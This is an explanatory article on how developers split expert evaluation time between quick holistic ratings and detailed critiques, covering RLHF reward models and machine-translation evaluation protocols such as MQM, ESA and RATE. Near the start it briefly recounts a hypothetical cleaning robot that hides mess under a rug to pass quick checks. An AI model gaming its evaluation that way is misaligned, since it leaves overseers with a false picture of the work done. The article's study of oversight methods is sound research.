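# Dividing expert oversight time between quick ratings and detailed critiques

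## Ratings, critiques and what each costs

Companies that build language models pay people to judge the models' answers, and use thousands of these judgments to train the next version of a model or measure the current one. A judge can give a holistic rating, which takes seconds to record and is a single overall verdict, such as a thumbs up, a score or a choice between two answers. A judge can instead give a detailed critique, which points out what is wrong and where. When the judges are doctors, mathematicians or programmers, their time is scarce, so developers have to decide how to divide it between ratings and critiques.

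Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a designer who can find out whether a system is behaving well, for instance by asking a person, but cannot do so often. In their example, the true test of an office-cleaning robot is how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug passes these checks. They proposed combining a few true evaluations with many quick ones, and learning when the quick ones are a good guide. In the simplest experiment they suggested, the system sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts. In a more ambitious version, it chooses the attempts on which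 it sees the reward.

Later writers extended the term to cover work that people find hard to judge. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of work, such as book summaries and large programs, that people struggle to evaluate at all. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the field purely in terms of difficulty, treating people's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, return to the 2016 definition and treat the problem as one of cost. The difference matters for a budget because more money buys more checks of work that is expensive to judge, but helps much less when the judges cannot tell good work from bad.

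### From a thumbs up to a full demonstration

Suppose someone asks a model for the average speed of a train that covers 190 km between 9:40 and 11:15. The model calculates that the journey takes 1 hour 35 minutes, converts this to 1.35 hours, and divides 190 by 1.35 to get about 141 km/h. The second step is wrong because 35 minutes is about 0.58 of an hour, and the correct speed is 120 km/h.

| Kind of feedback | What the judge records |
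|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down |
| Score | 2 out of 5 |
| Pairwise comparison | Worse than a rival answer that gives 120 km/h without working |
| Span marking | A highlight on the words "1.35 hours" |
| Step labels | Step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect, step 3 correct given step 2 |
| Written critique | "35 minutes is 35/60 of an hour, not 0.35. The speed comes out too high." |
| Correction | The same answer with 1.58 hours and 120 km/h put in |
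| Full demonstration | A fresh solution, written without reference to the model's answer |

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, scores and comparisons are holistic ratings. Span marks, step labels, written comments and corrections are detailed critiques. A demonstration is neither, because it shows good work without commenting on the model's attempt.

A developer can't tell from a thumbs down that the model confused minutes with hundredths of an hour, or that the rest of its working is sound. But finer feedback needs more rules. The last step in the example correctly divides a wrong number, and two careful judges could label it differently until someone decides how such steps should be labeled.

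### How a comparison trains a model

Pairwise comparison is the commonest form of human feedback in training, largely on the assumption that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out how developers turn such choices into a training signal. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

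P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The chance that A is chosen depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two.

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to estimate them. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each pair that a person has judged, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31 and training makes a larger correction.

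In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons of answers from a model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the original. The reward model replaces the human judge during training, so a few thousand human choices can guide millions of training attempts, and any mistake in those choices spreads just as widely. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point.

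A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two types of behaviour. Judges always value type A at 1. They value type B at 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlook its value on the other 60% and put it at 0. Type B averages 4, yet type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits those comparisons will rank A higher. Some interfaces record how strong each preference is, but developers mostly discard this information. Lambert reports that Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

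Other kinds of feedback can be used to train models in a similar way. A reward model can learn from scores by minimising the squared difference between its score and the judge's. A correction becomes a pair in which the corrected text is preferred to the original. Because the two texts differ only where the correction was made, the pair still carries some information about where the fault was. Step labels train a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Written comments contain a great deal of information, but Casper and colleagues describe turning them into a reward as a hard problem, complicated by imprecise wording and by cultural differences in how people use language.

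### Scores and comparisons can disagree

Scoring answers individually and comparing them directly can produce different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested both methods on 500 pairs of short chatbot answers. Thirteen paid annotators scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices on about 60% of pairs.

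That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, or about a third of those where both produced a winner. If a tie under only one method counts as half an agreement, scores and comparisons agreed 63% of the time. By the same rule, a single annotator making comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Switching between scores and comparisons therefore changed the verdicts about as much as switching annotators did, although the verdicts from each method were pooled from three people and so should have been more stable than one person's.

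Some of the gap seems to come from the form of the question. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators for their reasons and found that they weighed different qualities in the two tasks, so an answer's density could help it in one and hurt it in the other. The conflicts were also concentrated among pairs of similar quality, where a small shift in emphasis is enough to change which answer wins.

### Reading, deciding, recording

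For each item, a judge reads the work, decides what to think of it, and records the verdict. A detailed critique mostly adds time to the last two steps, so its total time relative to a quick rating depends on how long the reading takes.

Writing a critique adds proportionally less time when the work itself takes long to review, as some invented figures show. A fifty-word chat answer might take 15 seconds to read, 10 to decide on and 5 to score. If finding and describing the fault adds a minute, one critique takes as long as three ratings. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a similar measured ratio, with labellers taking about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. A research proposal might need 50 minutes of reading, 9 of deciding and 1 of scoring. Ten minutes of written comments would raise the total from 60 minutes to 70, so in seven hours the expert could rate seven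 proposals or critique six. Once the expert has read a proposal, it makes sense to write comments as well as give a score.

The calculation slightly underestimates the time critiques take. A judge who only has to give a score may skim, while one who has to name the fault must look for it, so asking for detail can also lengthen the reading. Casper and colleagues class corrections as high-effort feedback whose quality depends on the skill of the person making them. Among holistic ratings, a score takes more thought than a comparison because the judge has to decide what a 4 means, but a comparison requires reading two answers.

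Ranking produces more comparisons from each answer read. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine answers, each read once, yield 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent evidence, because a complete ranking of nine answers holds no more information than the answers to about 18 yes-or-no questions. The reward model overfitted when the team scattered the pairs through the training data, so the team processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

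These differences can easily make comparisons between kinds of feedback unfair. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, including robot walking and motorway driving. With error-free feedback, descriptions of whole groups of similar situations generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. But programs with access to the true reward supplied the feedback, and each kind got 10,000 items, regardless of how much effort a person would have needed to supply them. The ranking could be different if every kind got the same amount of money or time.

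### Noise and shared error

Experts can also spend their time giving second opinions. These help when the errors are noise, meaning they differ from rater to rater, because a developer can reduce noise by averaging several ratings. They help less with shared errors, which most raters make on the same item.

If five raters independently judge a question with two possible verdicts, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the question is harder and each is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right just 59% of the time. It would take about 27 of these weaker raters to match one person who is right 70% of the time, and about 95 to match five such people. So when a question is near the limit of what raters can judge, one better judgment can replace a great many quick ones.

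Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. If an item is so misleading that each rater has only a 30% chance of getting it right, a majority vote of five raters is right 16% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

The rate at which raters agree doesn't show whether their errors are independent or shared. Raters who are right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other on 58% of items. Suppose instead that every rater gets the same 20% of items wrong, and that errors on the rest are independent and keep each rater's overall accuracy at 70%. Two raters now agree on 82.5% of items, but adding raters can't raise accuracy above 80%. In three early RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, agreement ranged from 63% to 77%. A developer couldn't tell from those figures alone whether to hire more raters or better ones.

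Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while data from AI judges is the reverse. Human raters still have common weaknesses, such as favoring long answers, tidy formatting and agreement with the user's opinions. These weaknesses plausibly matter more as the work gets harder, because a rater who cannot follow the substance can still see length and polish.

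A critique gives other people something to check. Anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 35 minutes is not 0.35 of an hour, but with only a score of 2 out of 5, they would have to redo the whole train problem. Critiques do not remove shared error, however, because a judge who misses the slip will not write about it.

### Training a model and measuring one

Training and measurement draw on the same expert hours. Training can tolerate a good deal of noise because a reward model fits a pattern across many labels, so no single label matters much. The labels do need to be broad and recent. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when the answers come from the current family of models, so old labels lose value as the model changes. For measurement, a modest number of ratings may be enough. With 400 independent comparisons between two equally good models, the margin of error on the win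 rate is about 5 percentage points, and halving it takes 1,600. Such a test can show which model people prefer, but a developer needs critiques to know what to repair.

Errors that raters share are especially troublesome when developers use the same kind of judgment for training and evaluation. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually train a reward model on human approval and then evaluate the result by human approval, so failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide. If raters reward confident mistakes, the model learns to make them and scores better on the test. This is a reason to reserve some of the most careful judgments for evaluation.

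The form of the question can also affect the result. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator for both, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges made pairwise choices, the comparison-trained model's picks raised the win rate by 11.2 points over a random pick, and the score-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained model. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. Only the pairwise result gives this much support, since the gap when judges gave scores was just 0.7 points. The budgets were also unequal, with $600 spent on collecting comparisons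 and $150 on scores.

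## Translation: scoring a whole text or marking its errors

Since 2006, human judges have compared machine translation systems at an annual competition, now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Teams translate the same unseen texts, and the judges decide whose translations are best. The organisers have changed the judges' task several times, and *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the early changes. In 2006 and 2007, judges scored each translation for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and fluency. In 2008, the organisers switched to ranking rival translations, which took less effort and improved agreement between judges. In 2017, they replaced rankings with Direct Assessment, a single score from 0 to 100.

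These are all holistic ratings, which became less effective at separating systems as translations improved. At WMT in 2023, judges gave one score to each English-to-German paragraph, and their scores left many systems in a single group with no significant differences. Experts who marked individual errors in the same competition distinguished more of the systems. WMT was already using expert error marks to test automatic metrics by then, and in 2024 it added a cheaper form of error marking to the main competition.

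### One sentence under three protocols

In Direct Assessment, a judge reads the original and the translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100. Since 2022, WMT has added descriptions to points on the scale, which increased agreement.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a detailed critique. A trained expert marks every error in a segment, which is usually a paragraph, and gives each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The segment's penalty is then

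penalty = 5 × (number of major errors) + (number of minor errors)

A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to use. A minor one is a slip of grammar, style or word choice.

Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA), which combines the two. The judge marks errors as major or minor, without categorizing them further, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Their tutorial for judges uses the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt", which means "The dog ran outside". The ESA column below shows the tutorial's answers, and the other columns show the same opinions recorded under the other two protocols.

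| Translation | Direct Assessment | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog walked outside." | 80 | "walked": mistranslation, minor. Penalty 1 | "walked": minor. Score 80 |
| "The dog stayed inside." | 20 | "stayed inside": mistranslation, major. Penalty 5 | "stayed inside": major. Score 20 |

The MQM penalty has two defects. It grows with the length of the text, so a segment with two major errors scores 10, and the same segment written out twice scores 20. It can also count one mistake twice. For example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the judge marked both words.

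ESA avoids both problems by ranking systems on the judge's final score. The marks are mainly meant to make the judge look for errors before choosing a score, although a developer can also classify them later. Some researchers also use such marks to train translation systems, but WMT collects them to measure systems.

### Testing the cheaper protocol

Kocmi and colleagues tried ESA on texts from the 2023 competition. Each English text had 13 German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. Eight bilingual speakers judged the translations with ESA, ten translators repeated the ESA judging, and ten experienced MQM annotators used MQM. The answer key was a separate set of MQM annotations that experts had made for the original competition.

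Thirteen translations make 78 pairs. ESA put 74 of them (94.9%) in the same order as the answer key, and the new round of MQM did equally well. The Direct Assessment scores from the original competition did clearly worse. The tie is a good result for ESA because the answer key was made with MQM, which favours MQM.

ESA was also cheaper than MQM. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and MQM experts earned twice as much per hour, so one MQM segment cost about as much as three ESA segments. Kocmi and colleagues also estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to about ten times as much as a Direct Assessment one, because the experts are paid more and do the extra work of marking and classifying errors. They had no timings for Direct Assessment and did not measure how much more ESA costs than a plain score.

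The protocols differed much less on single segments. The rank correlation with the answer key, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.23 and 0.25 for the two rounds of ESA, 0.21 for Direct Assessment and 0.19 for the new MQM round. Since Direct Assessment did no worse than MQM on segments, noise alone is unlikely to explain why it was worse at ordering systems. The judges may instead share an error. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges who give only a score put more weight on fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors that experts marked in the human translation.

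ESA's final score also carries information that its marks do not. When Kocmi and colleagues applied the MQM formula to the ESA marks, the resulting ranking was further from the answer key than the ranking from the judges' own scores. As an attention check, they replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA judges scored the original above the damaged version 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time, so they often noticed that something was wrong and lowered the score without marking the fault. MQM annotators marked the damage more often (76%) but scored the original higher less often (78%).

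The study's ten MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the experts who made the answer key had marked 3.37 under the same protocol. Both groups still ranked nearly all the systems in the same order. So a campaign can miss most of the errors and still rank systems well, provided it misses them at similar rates for every system. A developer who wants a list of errors to fix needs the more thorough annotators.

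### Slower judgments by better-qualified people

The best systems are now close enough that this thoroughness may matter for ranking too. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) re-examined English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition, using the human translation and those of the seven top-rated machine systems. On their sample, WMT's original ESA scores separated the eight into only two significantly different groups, one of which contained seven of them. The full WMT data added only one more group, separating the human translation from the rest.

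Popov and colleagues then recruited 13 professional translators, who had to pass an editing test and an interview, and gave them as much time as they wanted. The translators used a new protocol, RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation), which has ten main error categories and a severity scale from 1 to 5, and ends with separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A second group of in-house annotators judged the same translations with ESA. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but did not need a translation qualification.

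| | WMT campaign, ESA | In-house annotators, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Distinguishable groups, by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Distinguishable groups, by MQM formula | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The middle column suggests that the new protocol accounts for only a small part of the difference. Under ESA, the in-house annotators closed two-thirds of the gap in errors and found four of the five extra groups. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the protocol. But their annotators also took much longer than WMT's, worked from guidelines with added Russian examples, and saw all eight translations of a segment together. Skill, time and protocol all changed between the first and last columns, and the researchers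 say they could not afford to have the same people use every protocol.

The 34-second baseline is also doubtful. It matches the ESA time in the English-to-German experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, and the RATE study quotes it alongside the 49 seconds for MQM, so it is probably not the time taken by the people who judged the Russian translations. ESA times also vary widely between studies. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on annotation software, reports averages of 124 and 145 seconds per item with two different interfaces. The 6.31 minutes is about three times those averages, compared with eleven times the 34 seconds.

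More marks do not necessarily mean more real errors, and Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of annotation quality. RATE translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, which is reassuring, although people who highlight more text will overlap with others more often by chance. The RATE translators marked only 65% of the errors found by the in-house group. When several in-house annotators judged the same segments, their marks overlapped 59% of the time. Many of the additional marks are probably real but subtle errors, and some will be matters of taste.

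The number of groups has a similar weakness as a measure of quality. Consistent judges will separate more systems even if they share a preference for the wrong qualities, so the extra groups show that RATE produced a sharper ranking but not that the ranking was correct.

The study contains something close to a matched-cost comparison. RATE translators earned double the hourly wage of the in-house annotators, so at the median times one RATE judgment cost about as much as five ESA judgments. Popov and colleagues also collected three ESA judgments for every segment, at roughly 60% of the cost of one RATE judgment. Averaging them made the scores more stable and moved the ranking slightly towards RATE's, but the ranking still had six groups, one fewer than RATE's.

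Marking errors was more useful for diagnosis. Two machine systems beat the human translation on accuracy, with 83.7 and 82.4 points against 80.8, but the human translation came first on fluency, with 87.1 points against 84.1 for the best machine. Errors of form were almost twice as common as errors of meaning but less severe, averaging 2.7 on the severity scale against 3.9. With only a single score, a developer would not have known that the best systems now need to sound more natural.

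Five of the six authors work at Yandex, which built one of the eight ranked systems. Yandex's system ranked fifth by overall score under both the original WMT annotations and RATE, so the new protocol did not obviously raise its rank. The in-house ESA annotators put it fourth. However, the recommendation to give fluency more weight would favor Yandex, whose system ranked third on fluency and sixth on accuracy.

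### The same protocol at two levels of skill

A second Yandex study comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked both professional translators and less-qualified assessors to judge 600 English-to-Russian translations with RATE. The translators took a median of 14 minutes per segment, and the assessors took 5. For comparison, standard ESA annotation for this language pair took about 68 seconds at WMT in 2025.

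The researchers treated the translators' judgments as correct and checked how often other judges agreed with them about which of two translations had the lower MQM penalty. Another professional agreed 75.3% of the time. Assessors agreed 68% of the time when they saw the two translations side by side and 65% when they saw one at a time. For 10,000 segments, the professionals would cost about $48,920, roughly seven and a half times the $6,500 for side-by-side assessors, whose agreement rate was about seven percentage points lower.

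More assessors might close some of that gap. If each choice were between two options and assessors made mistakes independently, a majority of three would agree with the professionals about 76% of the time, at a cost of $19,500. The study did not test such a vote, and assessors may miss the same errors. They found 56% of the serious errors that a professional had marked, whereas another professional found 65%.

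WMT's own annotators, who worked quickly, found only 12% of the errors in the professionals' answer key, while another professional found 47%. But 62% of the marks WMT's annotators made matched the answer key, compared with 44% of the other professional's. The quick annotators seem to have marked the obvious errors and skipped the debatable ones.

A combination of three language models, one of which merged the reports, cost about $1,720 for 10,000 segments, less than 4% of the cost of a professional assessor. It matched the professionals' error marks at least as well as another professional did. It agreed with their rankings 69.3% of the time, six percentage points less often than another professional did.

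### Checking the marks a second time

Better systems make fewer major errors, so comparisons between them depend increasingly on minor ones, which people agree about least. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared separate rounds of expert MQM annotation on the 2023 texts, counting two marks as a match if they overlapped by even one character. Agreement between rounds was 0.51 overall, where 1 is perfect. When the severities also had to match, it was 0.45 on major errors and 0.33 on minor ones. The language models they tested, mostly open-weight models with reasoning switched off or set low, agreed with people even less on minor errors.

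An expert can recheck a text they have already marked or check somebody else's marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested both at Google on news articles translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Professional translators received a set of MQM marks and could keep, change, delete or add to them. Some marks were their own, some came from another translator and some from an automatic system, but the translators did not know which were which.

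The experts kept over 80% of their own earlier marks unchanged, and between 62% and 67% of another person's. They also found some of the errors that the first pass had missed. When rechecking their own work, they marked additional errors equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. When checking another person's work, they marked between 55% and 59% more.

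To see whether people would simply trust existing marks, Riley and colleagues planted false major errors on words that no earlier annotator had faulted. Translators deleted most of them but left 13% unchanged in the Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in the English-to-German ones. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. A re-annotation campaign could plant some false errors to identify such reviewers.

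Re-annotation also increased agreement between annotators. In English to German, two annotators working alone agreed 57% of the time on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. After a second pass over both sets of marks, agreement rose to 66%. In Chinese to English it rose from 53% to 57%. But the re-annotated marks took two passes of work, and the original marks took one. Averaging two independent sets of marks would take about as much work as re-annotating one set, and might also be more reliable than a single pass.

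The test with automatic marks is fairer because it holds human time roughly constant. Starting from a model's marks instead of from nothing saved translators 12% of their time for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. Their work also generally agreed better with re-annotated marks produced only by humans. The automatic systems had found far fewer errors than people did, so the translators roughly tripled the number of marks, but even an incomplete list helped them. Almaghout and colleagues describe a related result for ESA, where a model pre-marked errors and filtered out segments that appeared to have none, which cut the annotation budget by 24%.

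### What WMT chose in 2025 and 2026

The organisers have not moved to slow expert judgments. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all the language pairs with human evaluation except English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, which used MQM. WMT spent some of its budget on second opinions, collecting two sets of annotations per translation for the ESA pairs.

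It also used harder texts. A model estimated how hard each candidate document would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. Harder texts can reveal differences between systems that don't show up on easy ones, without judges having to examine each sentence more closely. Human translations reached the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The system that automatic metrics ranked first for all but one pair did considerably worse when people judged it, so human judgments were still necessary.

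WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA for 2026. In this method, the judge sees several translations of the same document on one screen, marks the errors in each and scores each from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it with professional translators on ten English-to-Japanese translations of each text, one of them by a person. Showing three translations at once reduced the average time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 seconds to 53.7. The judge has to read the source only once for all three.

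Judges agreed slightly more when they saw three translations at once. Two judges' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 points, compared with 20 when they saw one at a time. The ranking from part of the data also came slightly closer to the ranking from all of it. But judges marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough marking. Time per marked error fell by only 13%. Showing three translations at once looks like an improvement for ranking systems, but less clearly so for finding errors.

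The organisers also planned to divide the judgments unevenly. WMT proposed to have people judge nearly every submitted system instead of first eliminating weak ones with automatic metrics, and to choose the next translations to judge as results came in. Zouhar and Kocmi's software, which WMT adopted for 2026, includes one method for this, which gives most new judgments to the systems with the best scores so far and assigns the rest at random, so that a good system with unlucky early scores can still recover.

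## Long answers: ranking them or highlighting their faults

Developers can also use error marks like WMT's to train a model. Two research teams that tried this with long answers reported that marking the errors took little or no more time than ranking the answers. This is plausible because anyone who ranks two long answers has to find most of the faults anyway.

### A reward model for each kind of fault

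Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had a model answer factual questions in a paragraph or so, using a few Wikipedia passages. They first trained the model, T5-large (small by today's standards), on 1,000 human-written answers. For each of about 2,850 further questions, crowdworkers then highlighted the faults in one of the model's answers. The team sorted the faults into three kinds and trained a separate reward model for each.

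| Kind of fault | Text that each reward covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| Wrong or unsupported facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The middle column reflects how well the workers agreed. Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant or repetitive, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

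A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary RLHF gives a single score when the answer is finished. Wu and colleagues gave a reward each time a unit of text ended:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(unit of kind k ending at t) − β × log(P(t) / P₀(t))

Rₖ is the output of the reward model for fault k, and wₖ is its weight. The first two reward models output +1 for no error and −1 for an error, and the third outputs a score for the whole answer. If no unit judged for fault k ends at token t, that fault's term is zero. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It compares P(t), the probability that the current model gives the token, with P₀(t), the probability that the original model gave it.

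In the team's illustration, a model is asked whether water boils sooner at high altitude. Its first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, which earns 0.3 for relevance but loses 0.5 for accuracy. The second sentence correctly says that the boiling point is lower, which earns 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. The whole answer earns another 0.3 for completeness. A reward model trained on rankings would give the answer a single score, here −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

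### What six minutes bought

Both kinds of feedback took a worker about 6 minutes per question and cost $1.65. For that price, a worker could highlight the faults in one answer, mark the passage sentences containing the missing information, and write a corrected version. Or the worker could read four answers and compare all six pairs. The detailed feedback therefore cost four times as much per answer.

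The experiment therefore compares the two kinds of feedback at roughly equal cost, about $4,700 each on the training questions. The model trained on marks did slightly better. When workers compared overall quality on 200 test questions, they preferred its answer 61 times and the ranking-trained model's answer 49 times, with 90 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in four. The marks-trained model had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins, 19 losses and 142 ties. It also made fewer factual errors.

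The form of each test probably affected these results. The group of workers that marked the training data also counted errors in the test answers, using the same definitions, which favors the model trained on marks. The overall comparison favors the model trained on rankings, for the reason Bansal and colleagues found with scores and comparisons, so it is encouraging that the model trained on marks did at least about as well there.

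Wu and colleagues also report that their ranking-based reward model predicted held-out human choices only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their completeness reward model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. They take this as a sign that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous than judgments of one fault. That may be true, but an algorithm created the completeness pairs by checking which answers drew on the same passage sentences as the worker's correction. Such labels are probably more consistent than human choices, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable. Because the algorithm used the corrections, part of the benefit of "marks" also came from them.

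Separate reward models also let a developer change the weights without collecting new feedback. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a quarter on average and made them less factual. Lowering it to 0.2 produced longer answers with fewer factual errors. With rankings, each worker makes this trade-off privately, and the developer cannot later separate relevance from accuracy. The relevance marks also kept the model from padding its answers. When the team removed the relevance reward model, answers grew by about three-quarters and contained large amounts of text copied from the passages.

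A second experiment tested the timing of rewards, using an existing toxicity detector instead of new human feedback. The model had to continue a piece of text without becoming toxic. One version received a single reward for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so both methods rated the text as a whole in the same way. Yet the average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Feedback that locates the fault can evidently help a model learn, although the experiment doesn't show that people can provide it accurately or cheaply.

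### Rewriting an answer one fault at a time

In the second study, the marks do not train a reward model. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used them as instructions for rewriting. They took restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each question. The method then had four steps:

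1. An annotator highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and finally chose the better answer.
2. The same 8B model received one of the answers with all its marks and rewrote the first disliked passage.
3. It rewrote the second disliked passage in the new version, and so on until it had dealt with every complaint. The team calls the resulting series of versions an improvement chain.
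4. Each pair of neighboring versions became a training pair, with the later version as the winner.

Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer and liked 0.5. The 277 annotated answers therefore yielded 1,303 rewriting steps. The team trained the 8B model on pairs from these steps, using methods related to direct preference optimisation, and trained other copies on rankings or on other parts of the chains. They then had people and a GPT-4-based judge compare the models' answers, and converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess.

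| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Human rankings of two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighboring versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighboring versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

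The full method beat training on rankings by 169 points with human judges, which corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (a 51% to 81% win rate), because the human test had only 263 comparisons spread over seven models and 40 questions. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons, which gave a gap of 253 points with a much narrower interval. The method very likely beat rankings, but the human test was too small to measure the gap precisely.

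Adding marks to rankings raised Elo by 169 points. According to a footnote in the study, the method raised Elo from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time, but 1612 is the score for training on the original answer and the final rewrite, which also requires the annotator's marks. The 22-point difference therefore measures the benefit of breaking the rewrite into steps, and it is too small to distinguish from zero.

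CH-Wang and colleagues also count the training pairs, and estimate that marking yields pairs more than nine times as fast as ranking. This difference matters less than it appears to, because training on 277 of the stepwise pairs worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. They warn against simply counting pairs. They also suggest that marking one passage per answer could be enough, but they did not test this. The 277 pairs came from chains for which the rewriting model had seen every mark, and the model trained on them had first learned to imitate the final rewrites.

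The ranking-trained model also used a different loss function and started from the original Llama, while the others started from the copy trained on final rewrites. Neither difference looks like the main cause of the gap, because imitating the final rewrites did not raise the rating by itself, and the team chose the best of four loss functions for each kind of data. The rankings may even have been unusually good, because the annotators chose between the answers after marking both.

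### How long the marks took

Annotators took 419 seconds to rank a pair of answers, and 455 seconds to mark and rank a pair. Marking added only 36 seconds, or 9%, for about ten highlights and forty ticked reasons. That is less than four seconds per highlight, which is hardly enough to do all the marking on top of the usual ranking work. Annotators probably spent less time deciding which answer was better once they had marked the faults. CH-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that ranking two long answers to a hard question is already slow because the annotator has to reason about the faults.

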